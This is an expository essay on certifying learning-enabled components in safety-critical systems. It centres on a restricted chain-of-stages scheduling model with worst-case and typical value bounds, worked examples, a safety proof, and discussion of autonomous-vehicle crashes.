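# Learning-enabled components in safety-critical systems: restricted computational models as a first step towards certification

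## Learning-enabled components and the demand for predictable behaviour

A learning-enabled component (LEC) is software whose behaviour comes at least partly from machine learning. Its developers fit it to example data, or let it improve by trial and error, where they would once have written out the rules. Engineers now use LECs in medical imaging, avionics, self-driving vehicles and mobile robots. Many of these are safety-critical systems, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as systems whose failure or malfunction can harm their users, the public or the environment. Most are also cyber-physical systems, in which a computer reads sensors, computes a response, and acts on something physical through brakes, motors or control surfaces.

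*Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty* (Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) describes a mobile autonomous system that must continually confirm that a designated area ahead is free of hazards, and must find any hazard within a specified time. For example, a trained classifier might label each camera frame "clear" or "obstacle", and a controller might brake on "obstacle". The classifier's answer could come too late for braking to help, or it could come in time but be wrong.

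*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective contractors of DARPA, the US military's research agency, compares two car braking systems. In the first, a driver operates the brakes by hand or foot and electronics carry the command. The second brakes by itself to avoid collisions, using a vision sensor, a trained neural network and a controller that learns the system's dynamics. Neema judged that engineers could provide safety assurance for the first system but not for the second.

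Neema defines assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence". Engineers usually present it in an assurance case, a structured argument that ties claims about safety to evidence. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, add that such a case covers a given application in a defined operating environment, so an argument about motorways does not cover farm tracks. Verification supplies much of the evidence. Verification before deployment means showing that the system's behaviour will be consistent with expectations (Burns and Jones, 2022). Certification is an authority's formal acceptance of the evidence. In civil aviation, according to the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, the process is based on the idea that developers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation.

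### Why the evidence has to come before deployment

No system is perfectly safe. The National Academies committee treats risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. Risk can be made very low. For commercial jets in 2022, the fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

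Nobody can demonstrate rates like that for a new system by testing alone. Testing self-driving cars enough to do so would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion, according to a 2016 RAND Corporation report cited in Neema's briefing. When DARPA (2017) announced the programme behind the briefing, it similarly said that comparing accident rates with those of human-operated vehicles would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and that simulation gives very little confidence about rare, catastrophic events. Relying on trials is also expensive because an error found late in development costs far more to fix than one found in the requirements.

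Safety engineers want to argue in advance about every run the system could have, so they need its behaviour to be predictable. Here, predictable means that they know limits no run will cross, even if they don't know what the next run will do.

### Uncertain timing and uncertain function

Running time shows how such limits work. The same program on the same processor takes longer on some executions than on others. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* attributes much of this variation to the caches, pipelines and memory hierarchies of modern hardware, and notes that the distribution of running times often has a long tail. Real-time engineers, who work on computation with deadlines, handle this variation by finding the worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper limit on how long a piece of software can run. They have many tools for finding it.

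Suppose the hazard check must finish within 100 milliseconds. If preparing the image never takes more than 30 and the classifier never takes more than 60, every run meets the deadline, even though no one can predict how long the next run will take. These limits are pessimistic, because the extreme cases are so rare that the system almost never uses all the time engineers reserve for it.

Engineers class running time and energy use as extra-functional properties because they concern how a computation runs, not what it computes. An LEC adds uncertainty about the result itself. In *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems*, Agrawal, Baruah and Burns (2020) observe that the worth, or value, of what an LEC computes is often hard to predict, and that their field has studied this functional uncertainty less widely than timing uncertainty. In the example,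 the 60-millisecond limit ensures that the classifier will have returned an answer, but not that the answer is right.

Baruah, Burns and Griffin (2022), in *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems*, later wrote in terms of correctness, saying that such a component cannot guarantee that its output is correct and that each output comes with a degree of uncertainty. This is close to the 2020 idea of value but not quite the same, since a rough estimate of the distance to an obstacle may have value without being exact, whereas an output of "clear" is either true or false.

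Agrawal and colleagues note that many deep networks consist of a known number of layers of matrix computations, so their running times are very predictable. An engineer may therefore know quite closely when a network will produce an answer, but have no firm limit on how bad that answer could be.

Functional uncertainty is separate from the concern that these systems may go on learning in service. DARPA stressed that existing assurance methods assume a system stops learning at deployment. Freezing the network after training would restore that assumption but would not remove functional uncertainty, because the network would still receive inputs that its developers never tried.

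### Why a trained network resists the usual evidence

Developers of airborne software have an established way to show that a program behaves as intended. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, summarises the approach, taken from the aviation standard DO-178C, as demonstrating that the software implements its requirements and nothing else, so that there are no surprises. Developers derive test cases from the requirements, run them, and measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercised. They must explain any code that no test reached, because a test may be missing or the program may contain a function that nobody asked for.

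Engineers can trace code to requirements when the code expresses the design. In a conventional brake controller, a reviewer can point to the line that compares pedal pressure with a threshold and name the requirement behind it. The program text of a neural network is mostly generic arithmetic that multiplies the inputs by stored numbers, adds the products and passes the sums on. The stored numbers distinguish one network from another. There may be millions or billions of them, set by a training algorithm that reduced errors on example data, and no single number corresponds to a requirement. Cofer therefore finds nothing in an LEC's source code that engineers can trace to design intent.

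Structural coverage fails for a related reason. One image sends data through practically all of that arithmetic, so a few tests can exercise nearly every line of code, whether the network is good or dangerous. Cofer's demonstration included a deliberately poor network that estimated the position of a runway or taxiway centreline from camera images. The team trained it only on morning images, then ran it at four in the afternoon to simulate unsafe behaviour. Better training data would have changed the stored numbers but could have left the code unchanged.

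Often there is no requirement to trace to. Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues point out in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that no formal, machine-checkable specification exists for distinguishing the pixels of a pedestrian from those of a colour photograph of a person. Smith and colleagues, drawing on Salay and Czarnecki, regard this lack of a specification as partly intentional, because developers who could write one might not have needed machine learning.

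The remaining option is to test on examples and reason statistically from the results, but the National Academies committee gives several reasons to be cautious about how much this can show. Training rarely drives the error to zero even on the training data, and good results there do not guarantee good results on new images. The available statistical guarantees rest on assumptions that fail in practice. Because images have so many dimensions, it is hard even to define which situations a set of training images covers. Small changes to an image can also have large effects on the output. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled a school bus an ostrich after a perturbation too faint for a person to notice.

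The committee also notes that an error rate of 5 per cent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, is considered excellent, while current safety practice supports failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for mislabelled images and the second is for subsystem failures, and because a vehicle can check one sensor against another. Still, the gap is so large that the committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it.

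Even an accurate output from an LEC can endanger the system, so whether the output is good enough depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Smith and colleagues describe a lane-keeping function in which an LEC locates the lane markings and estimates the distance to them. If the developers left temporary or removed markings out of the training data, the LEC may accurately measure the distance to markings that no longer apply, and the car may then drift into the neighbouring lane.

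### The two papers of 2020

One response is to analyse the computation around the network and leave the network's internals alone. Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2020), from Washington University in St. Louis and the University of York, take this approach in *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components*, a six-page paper for the Design, Automation and Test in Europe conference (DATE). They treat LECs as a problem in real-time scheduling, the study of what a computer should run and when. Three of the four researchers then developed the work in *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components*, for the Euromicro Conference on Real-Time Systems (ECRTS), which includes the optimal algorithms that the shorter paper had no room to describe.

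Both papers use a model of computation, a simplified mathematical description of what runs, in what order, with what resources and with what result. This is different from the machine-learning model, which is the trained network inside a component. The model of computation describes that network with only a few numbers, and it describes a conventional routine that could do the same job with numbers of the same kind. Both papers model a fixed chain of stages, each with alternative implementations, and the stages must together reach a target value.

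A version of the idea appears in the paper by Sarathy and colleagues, which Baruah wrote with engineers at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman for a 2019 avionics conference. The system described there also runs in stages, and a monitor checks after each one how much time has passed and how good the output seems. If a stage runs long, the system picks a simpler implementation for what follows, and if a stage finishes early, it can use a more sophisticated one. The deadline was the safety requirement, and the system improved quality when it had time to spare. In the 2020 papers, quality is instead the requirement, set as a target value that every run must meet, and the scheduler tries to finish as soon as it can.

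Both papers place themselves among three larger efforts. The first is DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, and both take the term "learning-enabled component" from Neema's briefing on it. The programme aimed for continual assurance, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) describes as assurance that engineers provide provisionally at design time and then monitor, update and evaluate during operation. Neema gave an illustrative target of reducing the number of physical trials, then 10,000 to 100,000, to one thousandth of that by the last phase.

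The second is the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York, which ran from 2018 to 2023 (University of York, *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*). The Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering-safety charity, pledged £10 million, and the university added £2 million (University of York, 2017). Both 2020 papers mistakenly name the programme's funder as Lloyd's of London, the insurer. The foundation's 2016 review of robotics and autonomous systems had identified assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to gaining their benefits.

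Of the three, Northrop Grumman's Bounded Behavior Assurance is closest in method to the papers. Sarathy and colleagues explain that engineers specify, before run time, the bounds on function and timing within which the system is safe. A monitor then tracks the system's state as it runs, and when the state nears a bound, the system puts corrective action ahead of its mission. Engineers using this method assume that an LEC will be unpredictable and try to limit how unpredictable it can be, much as a WCET bounds execution time.

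In the DATE paper, Agrawal and colleagues called their model "rather restrictive" but described its analysis as a "(necessary) first step" towards the safe use of LECs in safety-critical systems. They expected to extend it to far more general computations. In the later ECRTS paper, they wrote "necessary" without the brackets.

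## The restricted model: a chain of stages with guaranteed minimum values

Agrawal and colleagues describe a chain of n stages that run in a fixed order. Each stage has up to m implementations, and the system runs exactly one of them. In a car, for example, the first stage might locate nearby objects and the second might plan a path around them. The implementations of the first stage could be a small neural network, a large one and a conventional routine.

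Each execution of an implementation takes some time and yields some value, which the researchers suggest thinking of as progress towards the goal of the whole computation. A run counts as correct, and therefore safe, if the values along the chain add up to at least a target value, V. Performance is measured by total duration, and shorter is better.

Since both value and duration vary from run to run, engineers have to supply three numbers for each implementation in advance:

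- v is the worst-case value bound. The implementation yields at least v in every execution.
- vT is the typical value bound. The implementation yields at least vT in all executions except pathological ones, which are extremely unlikely in practice.
- c is the WCET, the limit on running time.

In the earlier DATE paper, Agrawal and colleagues used a fourth number, a typical duration. They left it out of the ECRTS version to keep the model simple.

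A schedule picks one implementation for each stage. If φ(i) stands for the choice at stage i, the schedule guarantees a correct run when

v(1, φ(1)) + v(2, φ(2)) + … + v(n, φ(n)) ≥ V.

The run then lasts no longer than the sum of the matching c values. A computation is feasible if at least one schedule guarantees a total value of at least V. Engineers check this by adding up the largest v available at each stage and comparing the sum with V. If the sum is less than V, no choice of implementations can guarantee the target, and they need better components or a different design.

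### A two-stage example

The ECRTS paper illustrates the model with a chain of two stages and a target of 10. The first stage has implementations A1 and A2, and the second has B1, B2 and B3. The paper gives no unit for the durations.

| Implementation | Guaranteed value (v) | Typical value (vT) | Longest duration (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| A2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B1 | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| B2 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
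| B3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

A2 and B3 are both quick. Each has a weak guarantee but much better typical results, the profile that Agrawal and colleagues give to learned components in their ECRTS experiments.

Two choices at the first stage and three at the second make six static schedules, meaning schedules that fix every choice before the run.

| Schedule | Guaranteed total value | Guaranteed correct? | Typical total value | Longest duration |
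|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 | 13 | yes | 15 | 80 |
| A1, B2 | 10 | yes | 11 | 50 |
| A1, B3 | 9 | no | 13 | 40 |
| A2, B1 | 11 | yes | 14 | 60 |
| A2, B2 | 8 | no | 10 | 30 |
| A2, B3 | 7 | no | 12 | 20 |

Three schedules guarantee a total of at least 10. The fastest is A1 followed by B2, which takes at most 50. A designer who wants a static schedule would naturally choose it. It needs no run-time monitor, because all choices are made before the system starts.

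This schedule has no margin, though. Its guaranteed values add up to exactly 10, so the guarantee would not hold if the engineers had overestimated A1's minimum value by a single unit. A2 followed by B1 has a margin of one unit but takes up to 10 units of time longer. The optimisation treats every bound as exact, so it preserves only the margin that the designers have built into the bounds or the target.

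All six schedules reach the target under typical conditions, but the three fastest are not guaranteed to reach it in every run. A2 followed by B3 typically yields 12 within 20 units of time, less than half the 50 that the best guaranteed schedule may need, but in a pathological run it could finish three units short of the target. Agrawal and colleagues rule out such a schedule, however rare those runs are. They recover part of the lost time by letting the system change its plan after the first stage, which lowers the time limit for typical runs to 30.

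### Where the typical bound comes from

The idea of keeping a typical bound alongside a worst-case one comes from research on response times. Worst-case bounds on response times are pessimistic partly because the analysis overestimates and partly because some worst cases are real but very rare. *Formal Analysis of Sporadic Overload in Real-Time Systems* (Quinton, Hanke and Ernst, 2012) examines one source of these rare cases. A task that normally runs at regular intervals occasionally receives extra requests, which delay lower-priority tasks on the same processor.

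The method analyses the system twice, once with the extra requests and once without them. The first analysis gives a response-time limit that always holds, and the second gives a lower, typical limit. The method then calculates how often a response can exceed the typical limit. In a test on a recorded trace from a running-gear system with 12 tasks, leaving out about 0.4 per cent of one task's activations cut the response-time limit of a low-priority task from 8.616 to 4.288 milliseconds. At most 7 of any 163 consecutive runs of the low-priority task could take longer than the lower limit.

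*Challenges and New Trends in Probabilistic Timing Analysis* (Quinton, Ernst and colleagues, 2012) describes three ingredients of typical-case analysis: a safe model, a typical model that leaves out unlikely behaviour, and a measure of the distance between them. The 2020 papers apply the two models to value, with the direction reversed because a long response is bad and a high value is good. They don't include a measure of the distance between the models. Their model has no bound like "at most 7 in 163", and they don't quantify "extremely unlikely".

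This gap does not threaten safety within the model, because correctness depends only on v, but it limits what engineers can say about speed. If the typical bounds hold, the system finishes within a known time, but the model provides no way to calculate what fraction of runs will be slower. A designer who has to show that a robot can keep working at a useful pace would want that figure.

The DATE paper uses the term loosely in its experiments. Agrawal and colleagues define vT as a bound that fails only in pathological executions, but in their simulations they set it to the expected value, which is an average. When values spread evenly around their average, about half of all executions fall below it, which is too many to count as pathological.

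Both papers briefly suggest the same methods for finding the bounds. Engineers could find the worst-case bound by static analysis, which means examining an implementation without running it and proving what value it must yield under pessimistic assumptions. They could find the typical bound by measurement, running the implementation under a wide range of typical conditions and taking the smallest value they saw.

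Measurement could not also supply the worst-case bound. For running time, *Challenges and New Trends* explains that a very long, very improbable execution may never occur in a simulation, so the longest measured time can be shorter than the true maximum. A limit from static analysis usually lies above the true maximum. Similarly, the smallest value measured in a test campaign may be higher than the true minimum.

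*In Search of Butterflies* (Zini, Marković and colleagues, 2024) notes that even for running time, engineers often have only measured estimates, which are not sound worst-case bounds. In 2020, methods for guaranteeing a minimum value for a learned component did not yet exist. Agrawal and colleagues called developing them a major "ask" and said they saw no other path to using LECs safely.

### What the restrictions exclude

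Few real systems fit the model as it stands. Agrawal and colleagues discuss some of its restrictions themselves, and others follow from the definition.

The order of the stages is fixed, and each stage runs one implementation. This excludes a robot that changes the order in which it uses its camera, laser scanner and radar to suit the light and weather, and one that runs two detectors on the same scene and combines their outputs. That is a serious omission, because Baruah and colleagues later argued that a single learned component is unlikely to be confident enough for safety-critical use and that a system will need several different ones. Their 2022 model does not fix the order.

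The stages also do not pass on any information that changes how later stages perform. The bounds for B1 are the same whatever happened in the first stage. Agrawal and colleagues give an example of what this leaves out, in which one stage counts the people in an image and the next offers several classifiers, some of which work better or worse depending on how many people there are. They say that such dependence would make the optimisation harder but would not change their feasibility test, because each implementation would still have a worst-case value.

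That is true, but the worst-case value for a later stage would have to hold for everything an earlier stage might output, including its worst mistakes. A path planner may perform very well on an accurate list of obstacles but be useless on a list that omits one. Its v would have to reflect the second case and might be close to zero. The definition of feasibility would still apply, but many computations would no longer meet it.

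For adaptive schedules, the model also requires the system to determine, after each stage, how much value that stage yielded. Static schedules don't need this information because they are fixed in advance. The requirement is reasonable for some tasks, such as path planning, where a program can check whether a planned path crosses any obstacle on the map. It is much harder to meet for the detector that produced the map, because the car has no separate list of pedestrians that would reveal one the detector missed. The adaptive version of the model therefore does not cover components that fail without any sign of failure.

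Agrawal and colleagues assume that running times are nearly constant, so each implementation takes about as long as its WCET. This is true of many neural networks, but not of a planner that searches for longer in heavy traffic. The assumption is the mildest of the restrictions, because c remains a valid upper limit even when most runs finish early. The choice of schedule suffers, however, since an implementation that is usually quick but occasionally slow will look worse than it is. The researchers say that their methods extend easily to include a typical running time alongside the worst-case one.

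In the model, an implementation also has only one way of operating. Some real components have several modes that trade value against time. If there are only a few, designers can model each mode as a separate implementation. Components such as anytime algorithms are harder to model because they keep improving an answer until stopped, and so have a continuous range of durations and values. Agrawal and colleagues were not sure that their own algorithms would work for such a range.

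Finally, the model has no deadline. The scheduler tries to finish early, but a run that reaches the target after an hour still counts as correct. For a static schedule, an engineer can check the limit of 50 against whatever deadline applies. The method that favours typical runs needs more care, because it lowers the limit to 30 in typical runs of the example but allows 60 in the others. It can therefore miss a deadline of 55 that the best static schedule always meets.

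In the model, the value of a correct detection does not depend on when it arrives, but in a moving vehicle a later detection is worth less. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and the child reported minor injuries, according to preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). In a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, Waymo said that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. At 17 mph, each tenth of a second of delay in detection means the car travels about three quarters of a metre further before it can respond.

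### When one stage cannot make up for another

The restriction that matters most for safety is that values are added across stages, because this determines which runs count as safe. A high value at one stage can therefore offset a low value at another.

Some safety requirements work like this. Suppose that one stage estimates a car's position in its lane to within 20 centimetres, and the next steers the car to within 30 centimetres of where it intends to go. The car is never more than 50 centimetres from its intended line. If the lane leaves a margin of 60 centimetres, the design is safe, and a designer could accept a less accurate position estimate in exchange for more accurate steering. Because errors add up, unused margin does too, so a stage's value can be the margin it leaves unused.

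Detecting a pedestrian and planning a path are related differently. Suppose the first stage of the example is detection, the second is planning, and a detection value of 4 allows for a missed pedestrian. A2 followed by B1 guarantees 4 + 7 = 11, so by the rules of the model every run is correct. But the planner works from the detector's list of objects. If the pedestrian is not on the list, an excellent planner will still produce a smooth and efficient path, but that path may go straight through her because better planning cannot supply the missing information.

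In the ECRTS paper's simulations, Agrawal and colleagues assume that a run may stop as soon as it reaches the target, without executing the remaining stages. This makes sense if value is progress on a single job. But if the stages are detection and planning, a car could detect a pedestrian very well and never plan a path around her. The researchers also mention an alternative in which every stage must run, with the quickest implementation used once the target has been met. The car would then plan a path, but possibly with its weakest planner.

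The same dependence between stages appeared in a real system in March 2018, when a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Euronews (2019) reported that the classification kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and other. Investigators quoted by Streetsblog (2019) said the system could not predict where she was going because the classification changed several times.

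The system had detected an object several seconds before the impact. If the stages' values were added together, the good value for detection could have helped offset the poor value for classification. In the car, the early detection was of little use without a correct prediction. The crash had other causes as well. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and the system's design ruled out emergency braking to reduce the force of a collision. The case therefore shows that one stage's error can ruin the next stage's work, but not that better classification alone would have saved the victim's life.

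Designers could answer the objection and keep the model by setting a minimum value for each stage. They would remove any implementation whose guaranteed value falls below that minimum and add up the values of the rest as before. In the example, a minimum of 5 for detection rules out A2 but leaves A1 followed by B2, with its limit of 50. Adaptive schedules would become slower, because the typical limit of 30 depends on starting with A2, and the best typical limit when starting with A1 is 40. The remedy also works only if engineers can show that A1 guarantees a value of 5 and that a value of 5 excludes a missed pedestrian.

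Another answer is to let each stage's value be the probability that it succeeds, given that all earlier stages have succeeded. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is then the product of these values. If detection succeeds half the time, the chain can succeed at most half the time, however good the planner is. Logarithms turn products into sums, so designers could take the logarithm of each probability, scale it, round it down to a whole number, and use the existing additive algorithms on the result. A stage that is certain to fail would have a logarithm of minus infinity, which no later stage could offset.

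So the problem is less addition itself than adding up scores that do not measure what safety depends on. But after the change of scale, a target for the product guarantees only that each run has at least a certain chance of being good enough, whereas the original target guarantees that every run will be. Engineers would also need probabilities reliable enough to support this weaker guarantee.

Baruah and colleagues moved to multiplication in 2022, describing uncertainty as "inherently multiplicative rather than additive", but they multiply the uncertainties of components that all check the same thing. If two independent detectors report that the path is clear, and their chances of being wrong are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10 million. The second detector may detect a pedestrian that the first one missed, but a planner further down the chain cannot make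 up for the error in this way because it does not observe the road.

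## Choosing implementations so that the target is always met

The best static schedule for the two-stage example may take 50 units of time. A system that measures each stage's value before choosing the next implementation can often finish sooner, because most executions yield more than their guaranteed minimum. However, an early choice could leave too much value for the later stages to make up. To prevent this, the scheduler that Agrawal and colleagues propose first rules out every implementation that could cause the run to miss its target, then looks for the fastest of the rest.

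### The safety check

The first step depends on how much value the rest of the chain can guarantee. Let Δ(i) be the largest total value that stages i to n can guarantee together. Engineers calculate it before the system runs, working backwards from the end of the chain. Nothing follows the last stage, so Δ(n + 1) = 0. For each earlier stage,

Δ(i) = Δ(i + 1) + the largest worst-case value bound v at stage i.

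In the example, B1 has the largest bound at the second stage, so Δ(2) = 7. A1 has the largest at the first stage, so Δ(1) = 7 + 6 = 13.

A computation is feasible if Δ(1) ≥ V. The example is feasible because Δ(1) is 13 and V is 10. The copy of the ECRTS paper in the US National Science Foundation's repository reverses this inequality at one point. Under the reversed inequality, a target of 1,000 would be feasible for this chain and a target of 10 would not. The paper's main statement of the feasibility test is correct.

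Now suppose the system is about to start stage i and still needs a value of r. An implementation of that stage is safe if

v + Δ(i + 1) ≥ r.

An implementation passes if, even when it yields only its guaranteed minimum, the strongest implementations of the later stages can supply the rest. At the start of the example, r is 10, so both A1 (6 + 7 = 13) and A2 (4 + 7 = 11) pass.

A system that runs only safe implementations always reaches its target. The proof shows by induction along the chain that r(i), the value still needed before stage i, never exceeds Δ(i).

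At the start, r(1) = V, and feasibility means that V ≤ Δ(1).

Next, suppose that r(i) ≤ Δ(i) before some stage i. At least one implementation is then safe, because the one with the largest v satisfies v + Δ(i + 1) = Δ(i) ≥ r(i). The system runs any safe implementation and obtains an actual value x, which is at least v. The value still needed is then

r(i + 1) = r(i) − x ≤ r(i) − v ≤ Δ(i + 1).

The last step is the safety check, rearranged. The claim therefore holds before the next stage as well.

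After the last stage, r(n + 1) ≤ Δ(n + 1) = 0, so no more value is needed and the values add up to at least V.

The proof does not use running times or typical values, and it holds however the scheduler chooses among the safe implementations. A scheduler that chose among them at random would still meet the target in every run. Engineers can therefore change the selection rule to improve speed, or base it on guesses that turn out to be wrong, without redoing the safety argument.

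The proof relies on the bounds being true and on the system never overestimating x. If A2 yields 4 but the monitor reports 6, the system calculates that it needs only 4 more. It may then choose B2 and finish with a total of 8. Underestimates can make the system slower but not unsafe, provided the scheduler credits each stage with at least its v.

### How much room a weak guarantee needs

The check is no stricter than the bounds require. If an implementation fails it, that implementation could yield exactly v, and every later one could yield exactly its own minimum. The target would then be missed whichever later implementations were chosen.

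The same inequality can be expressed in terms of spare value. Before stage i, the spare value is Δ(i) − r, the amount by which the chain is guaranteed to exceed the target if it uses its strongest implementations from then on. An implementation is safe if its bound is below the strongest bound at that stage by no more than the spare value. In the example, the spare value starts at 13 − 10 = 3. A2's bound is 2 below A1's, so A2 is safe. The spare value grows when an execution yields more than the strongest bound at its stage and shrinks when it yields less.

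This is useful for learned components because their guarantees may be very weak. If engineers could prove nothing about A2, they would have to set its v to 0. The system could still run A2 if the target were 7 or less, because B1 alone guarantees 7. So the safety check can admit a component with no guarantee, but only if the rest of the chain can guarantee the whole target.

Raising the target V to 12 keeps the chain feasible but reduces the spare value to 1. The check then rejects A2, because A2 and B1 together guarantee only 4 + 7 = 11. A2's typical value of 6 would have been enough, since B1 guarantees 7, and that run would take at most 60 units of time. The system must instead run A1 and then, in typical runs, B1, for a total of up to 80 units.

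The check prevents a very unusual run. The total would fall below 12 only if A2 yielded exactly 4 and B1 exactly 7. Both values are below the typical bounds, so two pathological executions would have to coincide. If each happened once in a thousand runs, independently of the other, both would happen together once in a million. The model includes neither such probabilities nor any assumption about whether pathological executions occur together. They might well do so, for instance if fog degraded both stages at once. In this example, the absolute guarantee makes every typical run up to 20 units of time longer.

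### Two tables for choosing among safe implementations

Often several implementations pass the check, and the scheduler has to choose between them. The quickest one may yield so little that the next stage has to be slow, so it is not always the best choice. Agrawal and colleagues solve this with dynamic programming, which works out the best choices for the last stage first, stores them in a table, and uses them to work out the stage before.

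They build one table for each of two goals. In the first, W(i, r) is the shortest time limit that the system can guarantee for stages i to n in every run, if it still needs a value of r. To fill in an entry, the algorithm considers each safe implementation of stage i, adds its time limit c to the stored limit for the stages after it, and keeps the smallest result:

W(i, r) = minimum, over the safe implementations, of c + W(i + 1, r − v).

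In the second table, T(i, r) is the shortest limit that the system can guarantee in typical runs:

T(i, r) = minimum, over the safe implementations, of c + T(i + 1, r − vT).

The formulas differ only in how much value the current stage is expected to contribute. Both use the same safety check, based on v, so the typical bound vT influences which safe implementation the system chooses but can never make an unsafe one acceptable. If a run may stop as soon as it reaches the target, both tables contain zero wherever r is zero or less.

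For the last stage of the example, the two tables are identical, because no later stage depends on what it yields.

| Value still needed | Safe implementations | Quickest safe choice | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | B1, B2, B3 | B3 | 10 |
| 4 | B1, B2 | B2 | 20 |
| 5 to 7 | B1 | B1 | 50 |
| 8 or more | none | none | no guarantee |

The tables differ at the first stage, where r is 10. For W, the algorithm assumes that A1 yields 6 and leaves 4, for a limit of 30 + 20 = 50. A2 yields 4 and leaves 6, for a limit of 10 + 50 = 60. The smaller limit is 50, so a system using W starts with A1.

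For T, the algorithm assumes that A1 yields 7 and leaves 3, which gives a limit of 30 + 10 = 40. It assumes that A2 yields 6 and leaves 4, which gives a limit of 10 + 20 = 30. A system using T therefore starts with A2 and finishes within 30 in typical runs.

Both systems can wait until after the first stage to choose a second implementation. Each then measures the value it obtained and looks up which implementation to use for the value still needed. The total time limit depends on that measurement.

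| Actual value of the first stage | Total limit after A1 | Total limit after A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | does not occur | 60 |
| 6 | 50 | 30 |
| 7 to 9 | 40 | 20 |

Starting with A2 is faster in typical runs, but if A2 yields only 4 or 5, the system has to use B1 and may take 60, which is longer than any run that starts with A1.

Whether starting with A2 takes less time on average depends on how often A2 yields less than 6. Suppose that A1 always yields between 7 and 9, and that every implementation uses its full time limit. Runs starting with A1 then take 40. If A2 yields less than 6 in a fraction p of runs and exactly 6 in the others, those runs take 60 and 30 respectively. The average is 30 + 30p, which is less than 40 when p is below one third. Executions that are "extremely unlikely" would be far rarer than that. However, a lower average is not enough if a run of 60 would finish too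 late.

The choice can also be sensitive to the target, as the following calculations for the same chain show.

| Target | First choice using W | Limit in every run | First choice using T | Limit in typical runs | Longest run using T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A1 | 40 | A2 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | A1 | 50 | A2 | 30 | 60 |
| 11 | A2 | 60 | A1 | 50 | 80 |
| 12 | A1 | 80 | A1 | 80 | 80 |

When the target rises from 10 to 11, the two systems swap their first-stage choices. With a target of 11, A1's typical value of 7 leaves exactly 4 for B2, while A2's typical value of 6 leaves 5 and makes B1 necessary. For W, the slow B1 is necessary either way, so the quicker first stage is the better choice. These choices depend on how the numbers at one stage fit those at the next, so engineers could not have found them by labelling A2 optimistic and A1 cautious.

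### Static, semi-static and adaptive use

Engineers can use the tables to fix a schedule in advance or to choose implementations during the run. A static schedule follows W on the assumption that every stage yields exactly v. In the example, this gives A1 followed by B2. An adaptive system starts with the same choice but replaces v with the value it measures. If A1 yields 7, it switches to B3 and finishes within 40.

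This flexibility cannot improve the limit of 50 that applies to all runs. In the worst run, every implementation yields exactly v, so the measurements provide no basis for departing from a static schedule. An adaptive system gains only in runs that go better than the worst case.

Engineers cannot build a completely static schedule from the typical-case table, because a fixed plan of A2 followed by B2 could finish with 8. Agrawal and colleagues consider a semi-static version in which engineers prepare a typical plan and an emergency plan for each point where a stage might fall short. The emergency plan can use the implementation with the largest v at every remaining stage. But this version also needs a run-time monitor, so they see no significant advantage over a fully adaptive system.

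The adaptive system also recovers better from a poor result at one stage. It looks up the best choice for the larger value now needed, still assuming that the remaining stages will behave typically. A poor result at the third stage of a ten-stage chain therefore doesn't force it to use the strongest and possibly slowest implementation at the remaining seven.

The researchers state that each method is optimal among non-clairvoyant strategies, which cannot know in advance what an implementation will yield. For typical-case scheduling, the repository copy gives the guaranteed limit as the first entry of W, apparently a slip for the first entry of T. As printed, the claim would mean that no strategy in the example can guarantee less than 50 in typical runs, but the paper's own strategy guarantees 30.

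T contains no limit for atypical runs. Engineers who need one can calculate it by following the stored choices through every value each stage might produce, which is how the 60 and 80 in the last column above were calculated.

Earlier work on routes through networks included such a limit. *Rapid Routing with Guaranteed Delay Bounds* (Baruah, 2019) gave every link a guaranteed maximum delay and an estimate of its typical delay, then looked for routes that would typically be quick but would never exceed a given end-to-end delay. In that problem, the system must limit delay and also tries to reduce it, whereas the 2020 model has no deadline.

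Before running an implementation, the scheduler can also use table W to check that c + W(i + 1, r − v) fits into the time left before a deadline. With a deadline of 55, this second check rejects A2 at the start and accepts A1, so the typical limit rises from 30 to 40. Every run then meets the deadline if W's first entry is within it, but the scheduler does not necessarily find the fastest typical schedule that meets the deadline.

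### Why finding the fastest schedule is hard

Checking safety takes very little work. A program can calculate every Δ(i) by processing each implementation once, which takes about n × m steps. Finding the fastest safe schedule by trying all of them can take far more. The example has only six static schedules, but a chain of ten stages with five implementations each has 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, and a chain of 100 stages with two implementations each has about 10³⁰.

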